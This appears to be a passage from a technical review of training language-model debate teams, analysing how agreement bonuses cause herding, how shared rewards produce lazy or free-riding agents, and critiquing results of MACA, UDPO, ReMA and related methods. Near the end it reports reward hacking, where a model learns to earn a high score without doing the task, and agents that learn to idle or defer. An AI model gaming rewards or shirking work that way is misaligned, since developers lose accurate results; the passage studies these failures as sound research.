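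Most of the increase in agreement was also present before the debate, in the agents' first answers. Training raised the number of questions with unanimous first answers by 107 and the number with unanimous answers after debate by 150, so only 43 of the 150 came from debate having a larger effect. The trained copies agreed more often in their independent first answers than the untrained copies did after debating.

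Accuracy rose much less than agreement. The share of questions on which at least two agents agreed rose 39 points, from 40.6% to 79.6%, while the team's accuracy rose 9 points with DPO training, from 49.6% to 58.5%. At that accuracy, the trained team answered roughly 290 of the 500 questions correctly. Two or more agents agreed on 398 questions, so if the run in the table was typical of the three, at least about a hundred of the agreed answers were wrong.

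Samanta and colleagues do not report, in the main text or appendices, how often unanimous groups were right or how many agents switched from a right answer to a wrong one. Without those numbers, the claim of genuine consensus is unproven. Agents can also agree on an answer for different reasons. In tests of untrained models on medical questions, *The Consistency Illusion* found that debate reduced visible contradictions between agents but made their reasoning less similar.

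### Whether debate gives a better target than a vote

If agents examine one another's arguments, the answer after a debate should be a better target than a vote on their first answers. The natural comparison is with a method that also learns from preferences but holds no debate. Prasad, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consistency Preference Optimization*, sample eight responses to a question and pair one that has the most popular answer with one that has the least popular answer. The method, ScPO, skips questions on which the leading answer has too few votes, at first fewer than half. It weights each remaining pair by

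$$w = \frac{\text{votes for the chosen answer} - \text{votes for the rejected answer}}{\text{number of responses}}.$$

If three answers get five, two and one votes, the weight $w$ is $(5-1)/8 = 0.5$. The loss is a DPO loss plus an imitation term for the chosen response, both multiplied by $w$.

ScPO also came close to matching training on gold answers, but without a debate. After two rounds of training on questions without labels, Llama-3 8B improved from 41.2% to 63.9% on GSM8K, compared with 64.3% for a similar method that used gold answers. On MATH, it improved from 14.5% to 19.7%, compared with 20.3% for the method with gold answers.

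Samanta and colleagues compared DPO on majority answers reached after a debate with DPO on first-round majority answers. The table gives single-response accuracy in percent. The untrained models' scores vary between experiments in the paper (Llama-8B gets 22.9% on MATH in one and 36.0% here), so only scores within the same table can be safely compared.

| Model | MATH: untrained | MATH: first vote | MATH: debate | GSM8K: untrained | GSM8K: first vote | GSM8K: debate |
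|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2B | 9.4 | 11.7 | 26.1 | 26.4 | 42.3 | 50.2 |
| Llama-3B | 40.2 | 43.6 | 52.7 | 72.8 | 74.4 | 76.5 |
| Phi-4B | 39.8 | 39.9 | 46.7 | 76.4 | 82.3 | 83.7 |
| Llama-8B | 36.0 | 39.7 | 53.1 | 67.8 | 80.7 | 86.0 |

Training on the debate majority was better in all eight cases. It also beat a version of TTRL in six of them, and the difference was within the margin of error in the other two.

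But the first-vote column is a weakened form of ScPO, because it uses three responses instead of eight and omits the weight $w$. Prasad and colleagues found that dropping the weight lowered single-response accuracy by 1.0 to 2.5 points. They also found that raising the vote threshold from a tenth of the votes to half increased accuracy on MATH after one round of training from 15.4% to 17.4%. These differences are too small to explain Llama-8B's 13-point lead on MATH, but they could explain leads of one or two points on GSM8K. The stand-in for TTRL is also inexact, because it changes the training method as well as the source of the target.

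An earlier experiment in the paper is cleaner because it kept peers' responses in the training prompt throughout and changed only whether the responses and the vote came from the first round or from the debate. Training on the debate again gave better results in all eight cases, by 0.6 to 10.0 points. This is fairly good evidence that second-round responses make better training data. It doesn't show that argument made them better, since an agent asked to try again may also finish an answer it had left incomplete. For untrained Qwen-2B on GSM8K, the number of questions with no readable answer fell from 205 to 69 in the second round, and the number with at least two matching answers rose from 114 to 203. The paper has no control in which each copy revised alone, so it is unclear how much of this improvement depended on peers.

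A further experiment tested whether peers' responses need to be in the prompt during training. On GSM8K, including them raised the team's accuracy after debate by 3.2 points for Llama-3B, 2.6 for Phi-4B and 1.4 for Llama-8B. It also increased the gain in average accuracy when agents revised their first answers after reading one another's, from 2.0 to 3.9 points for Llama-3B, from −0.1 to 1.2 for Phi-4B and from 2.2 to 3.5 for Llama-8B. With 500 test questions, each difference alone could be noise, but all six are in the same direction, so the trained agents probably learned something about using their peers' responses.

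### Good argument or deference

The models may have learned either to recognise sound arguments or to go along with popular answers. Either would make them more likely to give the majority answer, and would also raise accuracy when the majority is usually right.

A debate from the paper illustrates the problem. The agents are asked for the latest time travellers can leave home for an 8 pm flight if they must check in two hours early and the journey to the terminal takes an hour. The agents first answer 7 pm, 9 pm and 5 pm, of which only 5 pm is right. In the second round, the first agent switches to 9 pm. The third keeps its answer and explains that the others added the travel time to the departure time instead of working backwards. The final majority answer is 9 pm.

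MACA would label both 9 pm responses as preferred and the correct explanation as rejected. DPO would form two pairs from the debate, and in both it would make the correction of a real mistake less probable. In another debate, about a 20% discount, two agents with different mistakes read a correct solution and fix their errors, and all three end on the right price of \$104. Deliberation should work this way, but the debate gives DPO no pairs to train on because no agent is left in the minority. Samanta and colleagues acknowledge that their training data contain bad debates like the first, but argue that training corrects such failures anyway.

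The paper's example of a successful debate after training shows that the agents' first answers improved, but not whether the agents got better at resolving disagreements. The question is how far a car can travel on a full tank. Before training, two agents with the wrong answer of 48 miles outvoted one with the right answer of 300. After training, all three answered 300 in the first round, so they had no disagreement to resolve, and their second responses mainly remarked on how well they agreed.

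An experiment could separate the two explanations without any new training. The experimenter would write the peers' responses, keep them complete and of equal length, and show them to the model before and after MACA training. Only questions on which both versions finish their answers would count. The two explanations predict different changes:

| What the agent reads | If it learned to judge arguments | If it learned to defer |
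|---|---|---|
| Two peers with a right answer and sound reasoning | Adopts it more often | Adopts it more often |
| Two peers with a wrong answer and flawed reasoning | Adopts it less often | Adopts it more often |
| Two peers who share a mistake, and one who explains it | Sides with the one more often | Sides with the two more often |

The published results mostly resemble the first row, where the predictions are the same. Repeating the test with the peers' answers but not their reasoning would show whether the trained model was only counting how many peers gave each answer. Hao and colleagues did this with untrained models. The existing ablation can't show this because it removes the answers and the reasoning together.

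This training may have mixed effects. Samanta and colleagues report that the probability of majority responses stayed stable or rose slightly during training, while that of minority responses fell sharply. They conclude that the method works mainly by discouraging outliers. Many outliers are unfinished or careless responses, which a model is better off without. But a lone correct objection is also an outlier, and the labels don't distinguish it from the others.

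Samanta and colleagues note that MACA requires a model that can already solve some of the problems. With 256 tokens, Qwen-2B solved none of 40 problems from the AMC mathematics competition before or after training. With 512 tokens, it solved two before training and five after. They also note that MACA does not check whether the intermediate steps are correct and may amplify biases the model already has. Three copies of a model tend to share its biases, so a biased answer can easily win the vote, and training then suppresses responses that disagree with it. The experiments did not measure this effect. Samanta and colleagues suggest that future work try teams of different models, votes weighted by confidence and better use of the minority's reasoning.

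## When a bonus for agreement makes agents herd

MACA trains on agreement alone, but a developer who has gold answers can keep a correctness reward and add a smaller bonus for agreement, hoping that the correctness reward will stop agents from agreeing on wrong answers. Whether it does depends on how much each agent's answer can still change the team's.

### The last round

Take the mixed reward $(1-w)\,\mathbf{1}[\hat a = y^*] + w\,\mathbf{1}[a_i = \hat a]$ and a question with two possible answers. Four of five agents are certain to end on A. The fifth believes with probability $q$ that B is right. Its expected rewards are

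$$\text{join: } (1-w)(1-q) + w, \qquad \text{dissent: } (1-w)(1-q).$$

The agent is not pivotal, so the team answers A and the correctness term is the same either way. Answering A earns the agent $w$ more, whatever the value of $q$. With any positive bonus, even an agent that is 99% sure of B does better by answering A.

Grading each agent's own answer changes the result. If $\mathbf{1}[a_i = y^*]$ replaces the team-answer term, dissent earns $(1-w)\,q$, and it beats joining when

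$$2q - 1 > \frac{w}{1-w}.$$

At $w = 0.2$, the agent should hold out if it is more than 62.5% sure. At $w = 0.5$ or above, no degree of confidence justifies holding out.

### When dissent pays

Before the last round, a dissenter may still win the others over. Suppose the fifth agent keeps B, and with probability $s$ its argument makes B the majority answer. If it fails, it ends in the minority and loses the bonus. Under the team-answer version of the mixed reward, dissent beats joining when

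$$s\,(1-w)(2q-1) > (1-s)\,w.$$

The left side is the expected improvement in the correctness reward and the right side is the expected loss of bonus. Solving for $s$ gives

$$s > \frac{w}{w + (1-w)(2q-1)}.$$

With $w = 0.2$, an agent that is 90% sure needs at least a 24% chance of persuading the team, and one that is 60% sure needs 56%. Without the bonus, any chance would be enough for both.

The formula assumes that the agent commits to B until the end. In a longer debate that gives the bonus only for final answers, the agent can do better by arguing for B, reading the replies, and switching to the others' answer at the end if nobody has switched to B. It then loses no reward by dissenting early, but the final vote may be unanimous even though one agent was never convinced. If the bonus is given in every round, the agent loses reward for early dissent too.

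The formula also assumes that peers accept wrong arguments as often as right ones. Suppose instead that they accept the agent's argument half the time if B is right and 10% of the time if B is wrong. For an agent that is 60% sure, holding out at $w = 0.2$ gains $0.8 \times (0.6 \times 0.5 - 0.4 \times 0.1) = 0.21$ in expected correctness reward and loses 0.13 in expected bonus, so holding out raises its expected reward overall. If the peers switched equally often overall, but did so whether or not B was right, the gain would be only 0.05. Dissent is therefore worth more among peers that judge arguments well. As some peers begin to herd, the other agents gain less from dissenting, which can lead them to herd too.

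Under GRPO, models learn from advantages, and even a tiny bonus can produce large ones. Suppose a team debates the same question eight times and its majority is wrong each time. One agent joins the majority in six debates and dissents in two. The correctness reward is always zero, so only the bonus varies. Dividing by the standard deviation cancels the bonus's weight $w$, so the agent gets an advantage of $+0.58$ each time it joined and $-1.73$ each time it dissented, whether $w$ is 0.01 or 0.5. The bonus therefore has its full effect on questions the team always gets wrong, where the correctness reward has no effect. A developer can avoid this by not dividing by the standard deviation, or by discarding questions on which the team's correctness never varies.

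### Information cascades

Economists have studied a related problem since the early 1990s. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (2021) defines an information cascade as a situation in which a person's best choice no longer depends on their private information. In its example, people decide in turn whether to adopt something. Each person has a private signal about whether it is good and sees the earlier choices, but not the signals behind them.

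Suppose that each signal is right two times in three and that the product is equally likely to be good or bad. Ann's signal is favourable, so she adopts. Bob also adopts, either because his signal is favourable too or because it is unfavourable, which offsets Ann's, and he decides by coin toss. Two adoptions in a row have a probability of 5/9 if the product is good and 2/9 if it is bad, so the odds that it is good are 5 to 2. If Carol's signal is unfavourable, the odds fall to 5 to 4, and she should still adopt. Because she would adopt with either signal, the next person learns nothing from her choice and faces the same decision she did.

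Here the first two people start a correct cascade with probability 5/9 and a wrong one with probability 2/9. Otherwise their choices cancel out and the process starts again. In the long run, $2/(2+5)$, or 29%, of cascades are wrong, only slightly below one person's error rate of 33%. If ten people each announced their own signal, their majority would be wrong 14% of the time. Each person in a cascade acts sensibly, but most of the group's signals are never revealed.

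No one in this example gains anything by conforming. Hung and Plott (2001), in *Information Cascades*, tested what happens when the payment changes. People received independent signals about which of two states a random draw had selected, and announced their decisions publicly in a random order. Hung and Plott paid for one of three things:

- **The person's own decision being right.** Cascades appeared, as in earlier experiments.
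- **The majority of decisions being right.** Cascades became much rarer.
- **Mainly matching the majority, with a smaller reward for being right.** Cascades were substantial.

*Herding with and without Payoff Externalities* (Drehmann, Oechssler and Roider, 2005) reviews earlier results and reports that people paid for individual correctness followed a cascade 77% of the time when their own signal pointed the other way.

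The three payments resemble individual correctness, the team-answer reward, and a mixed reward that includes individual correctness and has $w$ above 0.5. The drop in cascades under majority pay makes sense because an announcement that reveals a signal helps later people vote correctly, which benefits everyone. A team-answer reward could encourage agents to reveal what they think for the same reason.

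Drehmann and colleagues also ran an internet experiment in which more than 6,000 people chose between two investments, usually in groups of 20. The right choice paid 10 points. In one version, people also received either 0.4 points or 1 point for every other member who made the same choice, so each member of a unanimous group of 20 earned an extra 7.6 or 19 points. Only this version produced extreme majorities. With the larger payment, the option that led after two people had chosen usually won, and the correlation between the early lead and the final majority was 0.86, compared with 0.08 when there was no payment for matching. Only six groups played for the larger payment, so the exact figure is uncertain, but the pattern is unsurprising.

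### What carries over to language models

In Drehmann and colleagues' experiment, people who were not paid for matching others followed their own signal 75% of the time, while theory predicted 59%. Relying more on one's own signal leaves the individual worse off, but it protects against cascades because it gives the group new information.

Language models may have less of this defence. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026), agents chose four of 48 unfamiliar songs by title, read the lyrics and decided which to recommend. Some agents saw how often earlier agents had recommended each song. The experiment covered 13 models and offered no reward for agreement. On average, seeing the counts moved the models' recommendations about nine times as far from their independent choices as it had moved people's choices in an earlier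 study. When the most popular songs also came first in the list, the models moved about four times as far as people. In that condition, for all 13 models, the first 30 agents' choices predicted later popularity better than the songs' independent appeal did.

The ratios are only a rough comparison because the people in the earlier study listened to different songs and downloaded them. Models with higher scores on a general capability index herded less, and GPT-5 came close to the human level when the list was sorted by popularity. Still, an agreement bonus would often apply to models that already give too much weight to the number of supporters.

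Unlike the people in these experiments, who each choose once, agents in a debate read one another's reasons and can change their minds again, so a wrong majority is easier to undo than a cascade. The team also has every agent's first answer on record and can fall back on a vote among them. But the theory assumes independent signals, which two copies of a model don't have, so their agreement provides less evidence than Ann and Bob's.

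Payments in a laboratory also work differently from rewards in training, because people know what they will be paid for and can adapt at once, while a model learns through changes to its weights over many questions. A model that learns to agree when the majority is settled may also start to agree on questions where its dissent would have mattered. The laboratory results are therefore evidence of which way the incentive pushes behaviour, but they can't show how strongly or how selectively a trained model will respond.

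### A mixed reward in practice

Tang and colleagues trained debating agents with a mixed reward in a method they call Uncertainty-Driven Policy Optimization (UDPO). They had found that untrained teams disagreed more, and changed their answers more often, in debates that ended in a wrong answer. On GSM8K, their measure of uncertainty in the final result averaged 0.67 for failures and 0.09 for successes. They therefore reward agents for reducing these signs of trouble, along with a reward for a correct majority:

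$$r_i = \alpha_i\, r_{\text{stab}} + \beta_i\, r_{\text{agree}} + \gamma_i\, r_{\text{conf}} + \lambda_i\,\mathbf{1}[\hat a = y^*].$$

The stability term $r_{\text{stab}}$ falls each time any agent changes its answer. The agreement term falls with the share of pairs of agents that disagree. If this share is $d_0$ for the first answers and $d_t$ after the $t$-th revision, then

$$r_{\text{agree}} = 1 - \frac{d_0 + d_1 + \dots + d_T}{T+1}.$$

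The confidence term $r_{\text{conf}}$ is 1 minus the average of three measures of the final vote: how spread out the answers are, whether any agent dissents, and the share of agents whose removal would change the result. All agents in a debate share the four terms, and only the weights on those terms differ between agents.

The main experiments used five agents and five revisions. A lone dissenter disagrees with the other four agents, so 4 of the 10 pairs conflict. The table shows the first three terms for a debate that starts with four agents on A and one on B.

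| What happens | Stability | Agreement | Confidence | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dissenter joins in the first revision | 0.95 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 2.88 |
| Dissenter joins in the last revision | 0.95 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 2.62 |
| Dissenter never joins | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.43 | 2.03 |
| The other four join the dissenter in the first revision | 0.80 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 2.73 |

If all the weights are 1, every agent's reward is 0.86 lower when a dissenter never joins its peers than when it joins them at once. A correct team answer is worth 1. If a dissenter is certain it is right and must either join at once or hold out to the end, it would need about a 50% chance of persuading all four peers in the first revision to make holding out worthwhile. Holding out for just one extra round lowers the reward by only 0.07.

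The stability term discourages some herding, because a dissenter has to change its answer to join the majority. But it adds a larger penalty when the dissenter persuades the majority, because four agents have to change their answers instead of one. It also penalises a change from wrong to right as much as a change from right to wrong, and only the reward for a correct majority distinguishes between them.

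Because the agreement term includes the first answers, it also rewards agents for matching peers whose answers they have not yet read. Agents can learn to give the answer the others are most likely to give, even though they cannot herd at that point. This could make their errors more correlated and weaken the vote.

Tang and colleagues set each agent's reward weights from its behaviour in a warm-up phase. Agents that show more uncertainty get larger weights on stability, agreement and confidence, and a smaller weight on correctness. The rule raises the agreement weight by 26% and lowers the correctness weight by 30% at the untrained team's average uncertainty on GSM8K. It is meant to steady erratic agents, but it could also affect a strong model among weaker ones, since a model that is often the only one to be right will often disagree with the others.

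### Results and missing comparisons

The five agents were Llama-4-Scout, Qwen-3-8B, Gemma-3n-E4B, Mixtral-8x7B and Phi-4. Tang and colleagues compared UDPO with two established methods for training teams, which they adapted for debate. MAPPO estimates the whole team's performance from information that no single agent has, and RMAAC trains agents to withstand disturbances in what they observe. The table gives percent accuracy on GSM8K. In the compromised teams, a program rewrote some agents to introduce plausible, hard-to-spot errors.

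| Compromised agents | Untrained | MAPPO | RMAAC | UDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.4 | 73.6 | 75.8 | 92.3 |
| One of five | 54.9 | 62.7 | 65.4 | 79.6 |
| Two of five | 41.8 | 50.6 | 54.2 | 68.9 |
| Three of five | 9.4 | 36.7 | 40.5 | 56.2 |

UDPO has a large advantage when no agents are compromised. It also raised accuracy from 71.8% to 88.7% on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and from 75.4% to 91.5% on CommonsenseQA. These gains, and the 56.2% accuracy when most of the team was compromised, would be unexpected if the agreement bonus had simply taught agents to follow the majority.

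It is less clear that UDPO made agents harder to mislead. With one compromised agent, the UDPO team lost 12.7 points on GSM8K, compared with 10.9 for MAPPO and 10.4 for RMAAC. It stayed ahead mainly because it started higher. On the other two benchmarks, it lost fewer points than MAPPO. A test for herding would need to count how often an uncompromised agent gave up a right answer for a compromised agent's wrong one, and these scores don't measure that.

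The experiments also don't identify what caused the gains. Tang and colleagues removed one term at a time and retrained the team. GSM8K accuracy fell from 92.3% to 84.8% without the confidence term, to 86.5% without the stability term and to 88.2% without the agreement term. The agreement term contributed least, and the order was the same on the other benchmarks. The paper and its appendix include no run without the reward for a correct majority, and none with that reward alone. Ordinary training on gold answers could therefore account for much of the improvement. The comparison with MAPPO doesn't settle the question, because the paper describes its version of MAPPO as optimising for consensus and doesn't make clear whether it was also rewarded for correct answers.

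Some of the paper's figures also conflict. It reports gains of 2.1% to 18.3% across five levels of question uncertainty, averaged over benchmarks and models. But the five-agent team gains an average of 19.0 points over the three benchmarks, and an average cannot exceed the largest of its parts. For a team of Qwen models, one appendix table lists UDPO at 90.2% on GSM8K without an attack, while the losses in another imply 82.4%. These conflicts do not overturn the main result, but they are a reason not to rely on its exact size.

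### Training without a consensus reward

Nath and Krishnaswamy (2025) report in *Learning "Partner-Aware" Collaborators in Multi-Party Collaboration* that rewarding agents for consensus was "counterproductive" in preliminary experiments and often made them less successful at the task or less correct. This is weak evidence, since it appears in a footnote without numbers, but it is consistent with the incentive derived above. They left consensus out of the training reward and looked for a way to make agents use good suggestions and resist bad ones.

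One of their tasks uses four cards showing U, S, 8 and 9. The group has to test the rule that every card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The right cards to turn over are U, which might have an odd number on the back, and 9, which might have a vowel. Suppose an agent plans to turn over only U, and its partner suggests adding 8. The suggestion is tempting but useless, because the rule allows any letter on the back of an even number.

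Their method, Interruptible Collaborative Roleplayer (ICR), works in four steps:

1. The agent reads its partner's suggestion and writes a response.
2. The program builds a second prompt with the same conversation and suggestion, plus a warning that the suggestion will definitely not improve the agent's performance.
3. The same model computes how probable each token of its original response would have been after the second prompt.
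4. Training rewards success at the task and subtracts a penalty for the difference between the two sets of probabilities.

The penalty is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, multiplied by a strength $\lambda$. To see its effect, treat the response as a single choice. If the agent would turn over the 8 with probability 60% after the ordinary prompt but only 10% after the warning, the divergence is

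$$0.6\ln\frac{0.6}{0.1} + 0.4\ln\frac{0.4}{0.9} = 0.75.$$

At $\lambda = 0.2$, the penalty is 0.15. Suppose instead that the partner suggests the 9 and explains why, and that the agent turns it over 90% of the time after the ordinary prompt and 80% of the time after the warning. The penalty is then less than 0.01. An agent that has checked an argument has less reason to drop its conclusion when told to ignore the partner, so the penalty falls mainly on deference.

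However, the penalty does not apply only to deference. An agent could also avoid it by ignoring every suggestion, and only the task reward discourages that. Nath and Krishnaswamy found that $\lambda = 0.2$ worked best on the card task. At 0.01 the penalty was too weak to help agents tell good suggestions from bad, and at 1.0 it made agents more consistent but worse at solving the task.

The trained agents were Llama-3-8B models, and each method was tested in 100 conversations of 15 turns per task, with GPT-4o as the partner making suggestions. In the second task, the group uses a balance scale to deduce the weights of coloured blocks. The score for this task combines how many facts the group agrees on with how many of those facts are correct. ICR and GRPO both build on PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm.

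| Method | Blocks: free dialogue | Blocks: fixed moves | Cards: free dialogue | Cards: fixed moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of GPT-4o | 5.97 | 6.04 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| DPO | 9.56 | 7.60 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| PPO | 7.37 | 7.81 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| ICR | 14.06 | 10.87 | 0.88 | 0.85 |

The comparison with PPO is the most informative because ICR adds the penalty to the same algorithm. Agents trained with the penalty reached more correct common ground on the blocks task, even though they were not rewarded for it. But the table does not separate good suggestions from bad ones or include agents trained with a consensus bonus. It shows that agents can reach agreement without a reward for it, but not how much such a reward would have hurt.

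### A direct test for learned herding

No study appears to have measured conformity before and after training with an agreement bonus. The closest evidence is that Samanta and colleagues found more unanimous debates after MACA training, but this measures agreement rather than conformity.

A developer could base a more specific test on the herding condition by training the same model twice on the same questions, once with $w = 0$ and once with $w = 0.2$. The bonus would apply only to final answers, and each prompt would state how many rounds remain. The developer would then show both models the same wrong majority, first with several rounds left and later in the final round. If the bonus taught the model to follow the incentive, the model trained with $w = 0.2$ should defend a right answer in the early rounds and abandon it in the last. If it gives up just as readily in both, it has learned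 a general habit of deferring, which would also do harm in debates where its argument could have changed the outcome.

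## Free-riding and lazy agents under a shared reward

A team-answer reward gives an agent a full point even if it does nothing, as long as the other agents get the question right. An agent may end up idle for three reasons, each with a different remedy: the effort outweighs the benefit to the agent, training cannot distinguish its idle responses from useful ones, or the training formula favours short exchanges.

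### When effort costs more than it earns

Suppose two agents are each right 90% of the time, independently, on questions with two possible answers. A third agent can guess quickly and be right 70% of the time, or reason carefully and be right 90% of the time. It is pivotal in only 18% of votes, so careful reasoning raises the team's accuracy by

$$0.18 \times (0.9 - 0.7) = 0.036,$$

from 93.6% to 97.2%. If the reward includes a penalty for the length of the agent's own response, and careful reasoning costs more than 0.036, the agent does better by guessing. This is free-riding. Without a penalty of some kind, a language model saves nothing by writing less, so it has no strategic reason to be idle.

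Guessing can be good for the team. When every agent receives the full point, the third agent weighs its cost of being careful against the whole improvement in accuracy, as a developer who values a correct answer at 1 would. At a cost of 0.05 per careful agent, accuracy minus total cost is 0.836 with two careful agents and 0.822 with three, so the developer should also want one of them to guess. The classic free-rider problem appears if the agents split the point three ways. The third agent then gains only 0.012 from being careful, so when its cost is between 0.012 and 0.036, it guesses even though the team would be better off if it were careful.

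Separate models could learn to have the same one always guess. Copies that share weights and a prompt cannot, because nothing distinguishes the copy that should guess from the others. Training also can't favor one copy over the rest, because a change that reduces one copy's effort makes the others less accurate too. With an effort penalty of 0.05, training would settle on a policy that reasons carefully about 77% of the time, where the expected benefit of careful reasoning equals the penalty. All copies would then guess equally often, so none would exploit the others. If the prompts assign different roles, a single policy can learn to write full responses in one role and blank ones in another.

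### Noisy credit and the first lazy agents

Even when effort carries no penalty, its benefit may be slow to show up in training. In the example, the trainer would need about 270 votes with a careful third agent and 270 with a guessing one before the difference in team reward reached two standard errors. Grading the agent's own answers instead would require only about 30 of each. Under the team reward, a guess usually earns as much as careful reasoning, so an idle habit that arises by chance can last a long time. A small pressure, such as a length penalty, can then more easily determine whether the agent makes an effort, although the noise itself favours neither effort nor idleness.

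The term "lazy agent" is older than language-model teams. Zhang and colleagues trace the problem to research on cooperative agents, including work by Sunehag and colleagues (2018) on value-decomposition networks, which learn to divide a team's expected reward among its members. In the original problem, one agent learns something useful first. The second agent's clumsy attempts then interfere with the first agent and lower the team's reward, so the second agent learns to do less.

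The same could happen to an agent that checks a planner's answers. Say the planner is right 80% of the time. An agent that repeats the planner's answer keeps the team at 80%, while one that tries to correct it early in training spoils more right answers than it fixes wrong ones, lowering the team's accuracy to 75%. Training then makes corrections rarer, even if practice would eventually have raised accuracy to 90%. Here the reward does encourage idleness, at least early on, and a less noisy estimate of the agent's contribution would only strengthen this effect.

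### A planner that did the reasoner's work

Zhang and colleagues presented their study of ReMA at ICLR 2026. ReMA's planner and reasoner take turns, using the same weights but different prompts, and every turn receives the same advantage, based on the final answer.

In one exchange, the agents must count the arrangements of the letters of ELLIPSE. The planner notices that L appears twice but overlooks the second E, and calculates $7!/2! = 2520$. The reasoner returns an empty response. The planner declares the discussion finished, and the reasoner gives 2520 as the answer. After training with Zhang and colleagues' proposed remedy, the planner asks which letters repeat instead of calculating. The reasoner finds both pairs and gets the right answer, $7!/(2!\,2!) = 1260$.

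Zhang and colleagues measure a step's causal influence by blocking the model's attention to that step and computing the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's predictions for the next step with and without the block. During ReMA training of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, the reasoner's influence rose slightly, then fell to nearly zero, while the planner's grew.

| Team | Accuracy on MATH-500 |
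|---|---|
| Untrained | 75.0% |
| Trained with ReMA | 74.4% |
| ReMA with prompts against idleness | 75.6% |
| Trained with the proposed remedy | 78.4% |

The prompts included instructions for the reasoner never to return a blank and for the planner not to work out the final answer. These instructions narrowed the gap in influence, but the reasoner still had less influence than before training. The first three scores are only three to six questions apart, so the evidence that ReMA made the reasoner lazy comes from the influence measurements and the transcripts rather than from accuracy.

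A team with a lazy member can still improve. Over seven mathematics benchmarks, ReMA raised the 7B team's average from 50.2% to 52.0%. But the same model trained alone with GRPO reached 55.1%, so adding the second agent hurt performance.

Influence also differs from contribution, because a confusing or mistaken step can change what comes next as much as a good one does. The measure can identify a reasoner that the planner ignores, but a high score doesn't mean that the reasoner helped.

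### Does the training formula favour short exchanges?

Zhang and colleagues attribute the laziness to a detail of how ReMA adapts GRPO to conversations. To keep long exchanges from dominating, the formula divides each turn's contribution to the update by the number of turns, $T$:

$$g_t = \frac{Z_t}{T},$$

where $Z_t$ is the contribution of turn $t$ before the division. Take two exchanges that begin identically and earn the same reward, one with two turns and one with four. At the turn where they diverge, the response in the short exchange has a weight of $1/2$ and the response in the long one a weight of $1/4$. The theorem in the paper states that the short exchange has the larger effect unless $Z_t$ is at least $4/2 = 2$ times as large in the long one. In the first 20 steps of training, exchanges with blank or copied responses did have fewer turns, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that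 the formula reinforces laziness.

That holds for successful exchanges. For failed ones, the paper states that the shorter exchange is penalised less, but the same weights penalise it twice as much. With GRPO's advantages, the two effects cancel if lazy and active exchanges succeed equally often. Suppose a group contains four short and four long exchanges, and three of each kind succeed. The advantages are +0.58 for a success and −1.73 for a failure, so the short exchanges contribute

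$$\frac{3 \times 0.58 - 1.73}{2} \approx 0,$$

and the long ones contribute the same sum divided by 4, also zero. The division changes how quickly the model learns from each kind of exchange, without making it prefer either.

Bias arises only if the length of an exchange is also linked to its success. If exchanges with a blank response end after two turns when they succeed but last four when they fail, their successes count at $1/2$ and their failures at $1/4$. Training would then reinforce blank responses even if they don't improve accuracy. This may well have happened in ReMA, but the reported averages don't separate successful exchanges from failed ones. The experiment that removes the division is better evidence than the theorem.

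### What each part of the remedy adds

The remedy, Dr. MAMR, makes three changes to ReMA:

1. It stops dividing by the number of turns.
2. It rewards steps for their causal influence. A single exchange gives an unreliable estimate, so the program averages the influence of steps with nearly the same meaning across all sampled exchanges.
3. It lets the reasoner discard its earlier responses and start again. A restart earns +1 if hiding those responses makes a correct final answer more probable or a wrong one less probable, and −1 if it does the opposite.

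After rescaling, the advantage of a step is

$$A_{\text{step}} = A_{\text{outcome}} + 0.1\,C + 0.1\,R,$$

where $C$ is the influence and $R$ the restart reward. Correctness therefore still carries most of the weight. The table gives percent accuracy for the 7B model on four benchmarks, with one part removed at a time.

| Training | AIME 2024 | AMC 2023 | Gaokao 2023 | OlympiadBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
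| One agent, GRPO | 16.7 | 55.0 | 64.6 | 48.6 | 46.2 |
| ReMA | 13.3 | 50.0 | 57.9 | 42.6 | 41.0 |
| Dr. MAMR | 20.0 | 62.5 | 65.2 | 52.3 | 50.0 |
| – still dividing by turns | 13.3 | 55.0 | 63.6 | 47.9 | 45.0 |
| – no influence reward | 13.3 | 52.5 | 63.4 | 45.3 | 43.6 |
| – no restarts | 16.7 | 57.5 | 63.9 | 50.6 | 47.2 |

The influence reward matters most and restarts matter least, although the differences on AIME and AMC are only one to four problems. Without restarts, the team beats the single agent by only a point. The untrained model hardly ever produced restarts, so Zhang and colleagues first fine-tuned it on examples in which GPT-4o had inserted faulty reasoning followed by a restart. Some of the gain may come from those examples.

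Over all seven benchmarks, Dr. MAMR beat the single agent by 2.4 points with a 3B model, 3.4 with the 7B model and 4.4 with a 14B model. Its training was also more stable. The 7B ReMA team's reward fell to zero after about 150 steps, while Dr. MAMR's did not.

Zhang and colleagues tried a more obvious remedy, using a separate model to score the quality of every turn, but training collapsed after about 30 steps. They blame reward hacking, in which a model learns to earn a high score without doing the task. However, their formula adds the score to the probability ratio that GRPO uses to limit its updates, not to the advantage, so this was not a normal test of scoring individual turns.

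### Paying an agent for the difference it makes

A difference reward addresses noisy credit more directly, by rewarding each agent according to how much worse the team does without it. Li and colleagues, who warn that a shared final reward can encourage free-riding, use this comparison to reward their Thinker and report gains that vary across models and datasets. Yang and Thomason also include it in their reward in *Learning to Deliberate*.

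Their method trains a small policy network rather than training the agents to write better responses. The network reads a summary of each agent's answer, reasoning and confidence, along with those of its peers, and chooses whether the agent should keep its answer, refine it or concede to a peer. With three Llama-3.1-8B agents, average accuracy over six benchmarks was 52.0% for ordinary debate, 52.1% after the network had learned from labelled examples, and 55.4% after reinforcement learning. All the reinforcement-learning runs in that comparison used the same reward and differed in the optimiser, so we can't tell from the scores how much the difference reward helped.

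Training raised the share of decisions to keep an answer from 19.1% to 78.8%. Yang and Thomason interpret this as better self-assessment, and they could be right. Suppose an agent is right 80% of the time, and refining spoils 5% of its right answers and fixes 15% of its wrong ones. Refining then changes its accuracy by $0.2 \times 0.15 - 0.8 \times 0.05 = -0.01$ on average, so keeping the answer is the better choice. But a lazy agent would also keep its answer, and distinguishing laziness from better self-assessment would require splitting the decisions by whether the answer was right.

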